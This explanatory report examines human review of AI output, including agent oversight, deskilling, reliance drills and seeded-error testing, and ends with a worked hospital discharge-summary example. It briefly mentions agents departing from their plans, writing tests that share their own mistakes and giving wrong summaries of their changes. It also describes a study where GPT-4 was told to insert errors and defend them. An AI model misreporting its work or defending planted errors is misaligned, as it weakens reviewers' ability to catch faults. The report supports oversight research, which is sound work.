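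Review also limits how much time a model can save. When OpenAI introduced GDPval, a set of professional tasks for testing models, it said that models could complete them roughly 100 times faster than experts. *Counting the Bandages* points out that, according to the benchmark's own paper, work with GPT-5 goes only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast once an expert reviews every output and redoes the failures. Even if GPT-5 never made a mistake, review time would keep the speedup below 3.6 times.

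In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested how AI affects working time. In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which developers could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. According to *AI-driven Software Development* (2026), the researchers attributed the slowdown partly to the extra work of reviewing and correcting suggestions.

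The average doesn't show what share of the tasks AI helped with, because no developer did the same task both with and without it. *Counting the Bandages* calculates that the data are consistent with any share from 3% to 82%.

The slowdown is also probably out of date. In August 2025 METR started a second experiment on newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the original group's time by 18% and the new group's by 4%, though either result could be due to chance. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI, and 30% to 50% held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Models have also improved since that experiment.

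The developers mistakenly believed they had saved time, so if the clinic wants to know whether the summariser saves time after review, it should measure the time instead of asking the locum.

### How developers oversee software agents

Developers who use agents have had to deal with large volumes of output sooner than people in most other professions. An agent is a program that plans and carries out a task by itself, for example by editing files and running commands. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All of them used agents at least weekly, 12 used them daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience.

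These developers did much of their oversight before an agent started. They listed things it must never delete, worked out a plan with it and split the work into small pieces. They rarely watched it work and relied mainly on reviewing the result, which was difficult because they hadn't written the code. One spent a long time trying to understand a program just to change a font size. When they asked the agent to fix a mistake, they had to review everything again because it might have changed other parts too.

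The researchers identified four shortcuts that developers used to get through this work:

| Shortcut | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it did | The agent departs from the plan |
| Taking passed tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests don't cover the fault |
| Skimming the output, the agent's reasons or its summary of changes | The fault is in a detail, or the summary is wrong |
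| Trusting the agent in an unfamiliar language or subject | The developer doesn't know enough to recognise the fault |

Relying on tests is probably the easiest of these to defend, because a test works just as well when the developer is tired. One participant argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests. But if the agent also writes the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests.

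The last shortcut is the most worrying, because developers check the least when working in areas they don't know well. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and said the code "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. The developers also used them selectively, which is a sensible way to divide limited time. One read and approved every line of code that other people's work depended on, while another let agents run freely on prototypes.

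The interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through, or whether the developers had once been more careful. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 119 software practitioners. Some turned to language models before documentation or colleagues but said they still verified the output. However, the studies of source links showed that people tend to overstate how much they check.

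### Skill in colonoscopy

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill concerns image recognition, not language models. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced a system that marks possible growths on the screen. The system was on for some dates and off for others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

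*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compares 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI, either in the three months before an AI system was introduced or in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and in 22.4% after it. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

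The study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and other things changed at the same time. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that the heavier workload may explain the drop. He also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent examining the bowel as they withdrew the camera. That time affects how much they find, so the study can't separate lost skill from hurried work.

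Even with the system on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it was introduced. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but it is another reason to suspect that the patients or the working conditions had changed.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

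| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change. The inexperienced doctors also had more than a year of extra practice by then, which might have hidden some loss of skill.

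The two results may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. It would then be more like a change of habit than a loss of knowledge, but it would still be a problem for a clinic that plans to keep its summariser.

AI may even help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report better results from doctors who trained with AI, but they studied only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, based on a search of the medical literature in summer 2026, cites only the Polish study as evidence of lost clinical skill.

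### Learning with a language model

Experiments with language models give better evidence about cause and effect, but they cover minutes instead of months. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave American online workers a series of fraction problems. Some could ask GPT-5, which already had the answers. The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

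In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of those last problems, compared with 74% for people who had never had it. They also skipped more of them. The way the researchers excluded weak participants may have exaggerated this difference, so they corrected the method and repeated the experiment. This time people who had used AI solved 71% and the others solved 77%. The smaller gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping no longer was.

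How people used the AI seemed to matter more. In the second experiment, those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference could be due as much to the people in each group as to how they used it, although the groups had scored about the same on a test beforehand.

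*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises two experiments with opposite results. Shen and Tamkin found that software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards. Contractor and Reyes found that access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test without AI. These gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant for explanations. People who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had access to it.

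Other studies suggest that people remember less of work they didn't do. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI got better marks for their code, but 48% could accurately recall a line of it immediately afterwards, compared with 85% of students without AI. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improved productivity but harmed understanding. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, but the two groups may have differed from the start.

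These studies measured whether people could do or remember the work, not whether they could find mistakes in it. They are most relevant to trainees, who may never learn to write a summary if the model always writes it first. An experienced locum still practises part of the skill if she reads the notes and compares them with the summary, but not if she only reads the summary and signs it.

### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

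Mitchell and colleagues combine these problems into one argument in their August 2026 paper. They say agents need human supervision while running, because nobody can test every sequence of actions beforehand. Supervisors need attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task, but prolonged use of AI weakens all three, so people become less able to supervise an agent as they rely on it more. This extends Bainbridge's argument about automated plants to language models.

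Developers may use people's approvals to train the next version of a system. If tired supervisors approve any output that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may make the system produce more output like that, which makes careful supervision even harder.

The argument is plausible. There is good evidence that people overrely on AI, but much less that months of supervising it make them worse at supervising, and the feedback loop is a hypothesis. Much of the evidence also concerns people who let AI do their work rather than people who check its output carefully.

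To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. This reply works better for agents than for the clinic's summariser, whose output doesn't change while the locum reads it.

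They assign different remedies to the developers who build a system and the deployers who use it:

| Developers should | Deployers should |
|---|---|
| Ask users for their own view before showing the system's | Schedule breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks |
| Let users decide whether and when to see the system's answer | Have people regularly do the task without AI |
| Require an explicit check before a consequential action | Teach people to notice when their attention is failing |
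| Group related actions so that users can review them together | Stop setting targets that reward volume |
| Automate checks that need no judgement | Choose reviewers who don't benefit from approving the output |

They also suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. They warn that employers could misuse such records to monitor staff.

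### Which remedies would help

Having reviewers commit to their own answer before seeing the model's has the most direct support. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that measures that force people to think for themselves can reduce overreliance on AI. Mitchell and colleagues cite this work and note that users may dislike systems designed this way. Commercial developers therefore have a reason not to build such systems, and deployers may have to insist on them.

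In a trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, kidney specialists answered before seeing GPT-5's suggestion. Wrong suggestions almost never led them to abandon a correct answer, but they also rejected many correct suggestions. The trial didn't compare this with showing the suggestion first, so the order may not explain either result. Still, people who have already committed to an answer may be slower to accept both good and bad advice.

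Answering first also takes time. If the locum had to write her own summary before seeing the model's, the clinic would save no time. It could instead ask her to note the patient's allergies and current drugs from the records, then compare them with the model's summary. She would be less likely to overlook an omission, and would get some practice too.

Breaks and rotation should help reviewers stay attentive, but they don't reduce the number of summaries to review. Rotation could make reviews worse if it moves reviewers to patients or tasks they know less well. Mitchell and colleagues base their recommendation of both measures on research in other settings, not on trials with people supervising agents.

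Only a cap on volume deals directly with the shortage of time. If the clinic has time to review only half its summaries, a cap forces it to hire more reviewers, make some patients wait or openly accept that half will go unreviewed. The cap keeps the clinic from hiding the shortage by rushing every review, though it doesn't solve the shortage itself.

The Polish study gives little support for practice without AI as a remedy for fading skill. Its doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI after the system arrived. That practice didn't prevent the drop in detection, and if AI wasn't the cause, the study gives no reason to require it. Unaided practice may still be worthwhile for trainees, who have more to lose. Staff may resist, as METR found when developers declined to work without AI even for pay.

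Reviewing a sample saves time and lets the reviewer give each case her full attention, but it doesn't correct errors outside the sample. If six of the clinic's 300 daily summaries are wrong and the locum reads a random 30, she will see fewer than one of the six on average. A sample is more useful for deciding whether full review is still necessary. In the example from *Counting the Bandages*, a deployer would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate was too low for checking to be worthwhile.

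### Fewer errors to find

Supporters of automation can argue that careful review matters little if models stop making errors. In the earlier table, a model that is wrong in 0.5% of drafts gives better results without a reviewer than a model that is wrong in 10% gives with an ideal one. A tired locum with an excellent model may therefore serve patients better than an alert one with a poor model. But the clinic should count total errors as well as the error rate, because the total also depends on how much text it produces. If the rate falls to a tenth of its previous level and the clinic produces eight times as much text, the number of errors falls by only a fifth.

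Automated checks could save reviewers time and help them stay attentive. Suppose 20 of 1,000 summaries are wrong, and a checking program flags 70% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. The locum would then read 63 summaries instead of 1,000, which would take about four hours instead of 67. Fourteen of the 63 would contain an error, so she would find one often enough to stay alert, but the other six wrong summaries would go out unread.

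The 70% is plausible for some tasks. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. But Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which would determine how much the locum still had to read.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar weakness in language models that check AI-written clinical notes, and five kinds of remedy still left the models too poor at detecting omissions to be usable. The paper cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as other errors, but only about a quarter to a third of either. The clinic could therefore let software check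 drugs and dates and ask the locum to look for anything missing, though at those rates she would still overlook many missing allergies.

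## How a deployer can test its own arrangement

Published catch rates come from other organisations' models, readers and tasks, so they are only a rough guide. A deployer can test its own reviewers by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the model's output and counting how many they miss. Asking reviewers whether the output is safe isn't enough. The doctors in the study by Biro and colleagues, mentioned earlier, missed most of the errors in AI-drafted messages, yet 75% of them agreed that the drafts were safe to use, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

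A hypothetical hospital uses a model to draft 2,000 discharge summaries a month. When a patient leaves hospital, their own doctor receives this summary, which lists the diagnosis, the drugs and any follow-up. The hospital is choosing between four arrangements: a doctor reviews each draft with the patient's notes, a doctor reviews it without them, a clerk reviews it with every sentence linked to its source, or nobody reviews it.

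### Planting the errors

The hospital first has to decide what counts as an error. *One note in three* reports that 28% to 97% of the same sample of AI-written notes contained a failure, depending on the standard. The hospital should therefore write down its definition before the test and use it for all four arrangements.

The hospital then needs realistic mistakes, which it can get by comparing a few hundred past drafts with the notes. In a pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors sorted errors in AI-written notes into accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias, and rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. If the comparison shows that the model sometimes drops a blood thinner from the drug list, the testers can delete one from a correct draft.

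To measure false overrides, the testers also need drafts that experts have checked and found correct. Without them, a reviewer who rejected every draft would get a perfect score.

No seeded error may reach a patient or another doctor. The software can hold each seeded summary after the reviewer signs it, tell her about the error and send out the correct version. It should tell her at once, because she might otherwise remember the false dose when the patient phones. It is safer to use old cases on a separate system, like the isolated platform for testing AI-drafted messages described in *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*. But reviewers would know they were being tested and might read more carefully than usual.

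### Reliance drills

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose running such tests during normal work, much as companies send their staff fake scam emails. In their hypothetical example, doctors use a model to draft emails to patients, and the model adds a small medical mistake to about one email in a thousand. The software stops doctors from sending these emails, and doctors can suspend the drills if a message is urgent.

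A doctor who misses the mistake in a drill gets a warning, and one who keeps missing mistakes might have to take a course. If many doctors fail, the employer might add safeguards or even withdraw the model. Hunter and colleagues recommend a debriefing after each drill so that doctors don't start rejecting good drafts. They rule out drills in live nuclear command and control, where misleading the user is always too dangerous.

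They define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem the person would have solved better alone. A drill doesn't measure this directly, because it doesn't show what the doctor would have written without the model. They outline a trial with at least 150 medical students to see whether drills reduce over-reliance, but have not reported running it.

One seeded error per thousand drafts would also be too few for this hospital, because it would plant only two a month and need more than eight years to reach 200. If it seeded errors in 3% of drafts, it would plant 60 a month. A doctor who signs 100 summaries a month would still see only three, so the hospital could assess its arrangement long before it could judge individual doctors.

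### Fake threats at airports and fake cases in a laboratory

Many airports have used seeded errors for years. Their software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these fake threats, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software added a fake threat to 2.9% of bags.

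The researchers compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. A screener whose score on the fake threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test. This is good evidence that planted targets can measure a real skill. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fakes, so a hospital shouldn't assume that its catch rate for seeded errors applies to real ones. The study also had no group of screeners who never saw fake threats, so we can't tell from it whether seeing them improves detection.

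The airport needed between 93 and 189 fake threat images per screener in each half-year to separate good screeners from poor ones with the minimum recommended reliability. Buser and colleagues recommend higher reliability if the scores have consequences for individuals, and reaching it took 214 images on average. The required number rose over the four years because most screeners' scores became so high that they hardly differed. The screeners may have improved or begun to recognise the images.

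Unrealistic tests are another problem. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images with fake threats. They judged that 34% had a visual flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners might learn to look for these flaws instead of weapons. The hospital would have the same problem if its planted sentences didn't sound like the model.

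A forensic laboratory in Houston has shown that tests can be hard to recognise. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hund, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the laboratory's quality staff submitted 973 fake cases between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 of them and identified only 51 as tests. According to Duke Law, the toxicology analysts knew that tests would make up 5% of their caseload, but not which cases they were. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* explains that the laboratory could hide the tests because case managers stand between its analysts and the people who request analysis. The hospital would likewise need someone other than the reviewers to place the errors and keep the list of them.

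### Signs of overreliance in how people work

Seeding takes work, so a hospital might prefer to look for overreliance in records it already has. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who rely heavily on a model but rarely check its sources may be overrelying on it, even if the usual measures look fine. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) proposes measuring how closely a person's final text resembles the model's suggestions. This measure is weak for summaries, because a doctor who signs a correct draft unchanged gets the same score whether or not she read it.

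In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for more detailed signs. They recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses of 77 people who used GPT-4 for three tasks: ranking items by their importance for survival, summarising an article and planning a trip. They had instructed GPT-4 to include plausible errors and defend them if challenged. They scored overreliance mainly by how many of these errors remained in people's final answers. For the ranking task, they measured how much worse people did with the model than without it.

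| Behaviour | Task | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Pasting long passages five or six times a minute without editing them | Trip | High |
| Reading the task carefully at the start | Article and trip | Low |
| Going back to the model for each step | Ranking | High |
| Scrolling quickly, then copying or pasting a long block | Article | High |
| Pausing, then asking the model follow-up questions | Ranking | High |

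The last of these is surprising, because the pause suggests that people had doubts. But they asked the model that had made the error, and one participant reported that it "convinced me". A doctor likewise can't check a dose by asking the summariser whether it is right.

These signs can't yet predict missed errors. Liu and colleagues' software found 154 clusters of similar behaviour, of which 54 had similar overreliance scores in data set aside for testing. Only 18 of those had clearly high or low scores. The researchers say they have too little data to build a predictive model, and that the 15-minute limit on each task may have caused some of the hurried behaviour. None of the five patterns appeared in all three tasks, so a sign that works for planning trips may not work for discharge summaries.

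The hospital could use its seeded errors to find out which signs predict whether its doctors catch mistakes. If doctors catch 60% of the errors after opening the notes and 15% without opening them, the share of summaries signed without opening the notes would be useful to track between tests.

### Errors left by each arrangement

Suppose 5% of the hospital's 2,000 monthly drafts, or 100, are wrong. This rate is plausible given that clinicians at a Dutch hospital rejected 3.1% of 292 AI-written summaries and only partly trusted another 11.6% (*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*).

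Of the hospital's 100 wrong drafts, 80 contain a lookup error, such as a wrong date, which a reader can find by comparing the draft with a line in the notes. The other 20 contain a judgement error, such as describing a serious finding as minor. Suppose the seeded test gives these rates, which are invented, like the hospital's other figures:

| Arrangement | Lookup errors caught | Judgement errors caught | Right summaries made wrong |
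|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor with notes | 60% | 60% | 1% |
| Doctor without notes | 15% | 30% | 2% |
| Clerk with linked sources | 75% | 10% | 0.5% |
| No review | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The doctor without notes makes the most right summaries wrong because she "corrects" details that are unusual but true. Adding the errors each reviewer misses to the ones she introduces gives the number of wrong summaries per month:

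| Arrangement | Lookup errors left | Judgement errors left | Errors added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk with linked sources | 20 | 18 | 10 | 48 |
| Doctor with notes | 32 | 8 | 19 | 59 |
| No review | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Doctor without notes | 68 | 14 | 38 | 120 |

By this count the clerk is the best reviewer, and a doctor without the notes is worse than no reviewer at all.

### Adding severity and time

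The ranking changes if the hospital counts harm instead of errors, for example if its doctors decide that a judgement error does ten times as much harm as a lookup error, and that an error added by a reviewer does as much harm as a lookup error. The hospital can't use ratings from 0 to 5 as weights, because an error rated 4 isn't necessarily twice as harmful as one rated 2.

Reviewing also takes time. According to *For the record*, clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note. Suppose reviewing takes the doctor with notes 4.5 minutes, the doctor without notes 1.5 minutes and the clerk three minutes, and that a doctor's time costs $120 an hour and a clerk's costs $30.

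| Arrangement | Harm points per month | Hours of review | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor with notes | 131 | 150 | $18,000 |
| Clerk with linked sources | 210 | 100 | $3,000 |
| Doctor without notes | 246 | 50 | $6,000 |
| No review | 280 | 0 | $0 |

The doctor with notes is now the best reviewer, and even the doctor without notes is better than no review. The first result depends little on the exact weight, because the doctor with notes is better than the clerk if a judgement error counts for more than about two lookup errors. The doctor without notes is better than no review only if a judgement error counts for more than about four.

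The best choice also depends on cost. The clerk costs about $43 for each point of harm she prevents. Replacing her with a doctor who has the notes would cost $15,000 more and prevent 79 more points, or about $190 for each additional point. The hospital should therefore choose the doctor with the notes if preventing a point is worth more than $190, the clerk if it is worth between $43 and $190, and no review if it is worth less than $43. The doctor without notes is never the best choice, because the clerk costs less and leaves less harm.

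The hospital should also measure how long its doctors take to write summaries themselves, and how many errors they make. In the Dutch evaluation, both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the summaries written by physicians, compared with 85.3% of the model's. A draft also doesn't always save time. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations with patients that found AI drafts could add to clinicians' editing work.

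### How precise the results are

If reviewers catch 40 of 100 seeded errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 31% to 50%. If they catch 160 of 400, the range narrows to about 35% to 45%. The range for a single type of error is wider. If the hospital seeded errors in their natural proportions, only 20 of the 100 would be judgement errors, too few for a useful estimate. It would do better to seed equal numbers of each type, then weight the results by how often each type occurs.

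Estimating the false-override rate takes an even larger sample. Suppose doctors with notes spoil three of 300 correct summaries. Their true rate could be from about 0.3% to 2.9%, so they could be adding from six to 55 errors a month. Even if the hospital knew their catch rates exactly, their monthly total could be from 46 to 95 errors, and the test would not show whether they or the clerk made fewer. These ranges also hold only if each result is independent. If two doctors reviewed all the drafts, the hospital would learn mainly about those two doctors.

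Reviewers may also do better during the test than in an ordinary month, when errors are rarer. Experts could check for this by auditing a random sample of signed summaries for real errors, as the hospital's version of a covert test.

The hospital would have to repeat the test when it changed the model. Suppose a new version gets only 1% of drafts wrong, with the same mix of errors, and the reviewers' rates stay the same. Review by doctors with notes would then leave about 28 wrong summaries a month, more than the 20 there would be without review, but it would still reduce the harm from 56 points to about 42. The reviewers' rates may change, though, because the remaining errors may be harder to notice. The testers would need to audit the new model's mistakes and seed new errors based on them.

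### What each position would do with the results

Supporters of qualified review would choose the doctor with notes. They would say that the clerk's low total hides the 18 judgement errors she leaves each month, and that a doctor who misses 40% of errors needs more time. They could also use the results to write a stricter rule, replacing the word "meaningful" with a minimum catch rate. They would have to reject review by the doctor without notes, however well qualified she is.

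The most encouraging result for supporters of open access is that a clerk with links catches more lookup errors than a doctor with the notes. These supporters would want to add a fifth arrangement, in which patients read their own summaries with the same links. The hospital couldn't plant a false diagnosis in a real patient's summary, so it would have to use volunteers and invented cases. But the volunteers wouldn't know the history in the summary as a patient knows her own, and that knowledge is one of the main reasons for including patients.

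If the hospital is to be responsible, it should decide how much harm is acceptable before it sees the results, and have someone independent check the results. With a limit of 150 points a month, only the doctor with notes would pass. If no arrangement passed, the hospital would have to stop using the model. It also couldn't blame a doctor for missing an error just because she had signed the summary, since it would have accepted in advance that doctors miss 40% of errors.

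People who want to remove the reviewer or divide the cases would look for groups of summaries with very few errors. At the rates in this example, a doctor with notes adds more errors than she removes in any group where fewer than about 1.6% of drafts are wrong. Weighting errors by severity lowers that threshold to about 0.6%. If the error rate for short, routine stays were below 0.6%, the hospital could release those summaries unreviewed and give the doctors more time for complicated ones. To be 95% confident that a group's rate was that low, experts would have to check about 500 of its drafts and find no errors.
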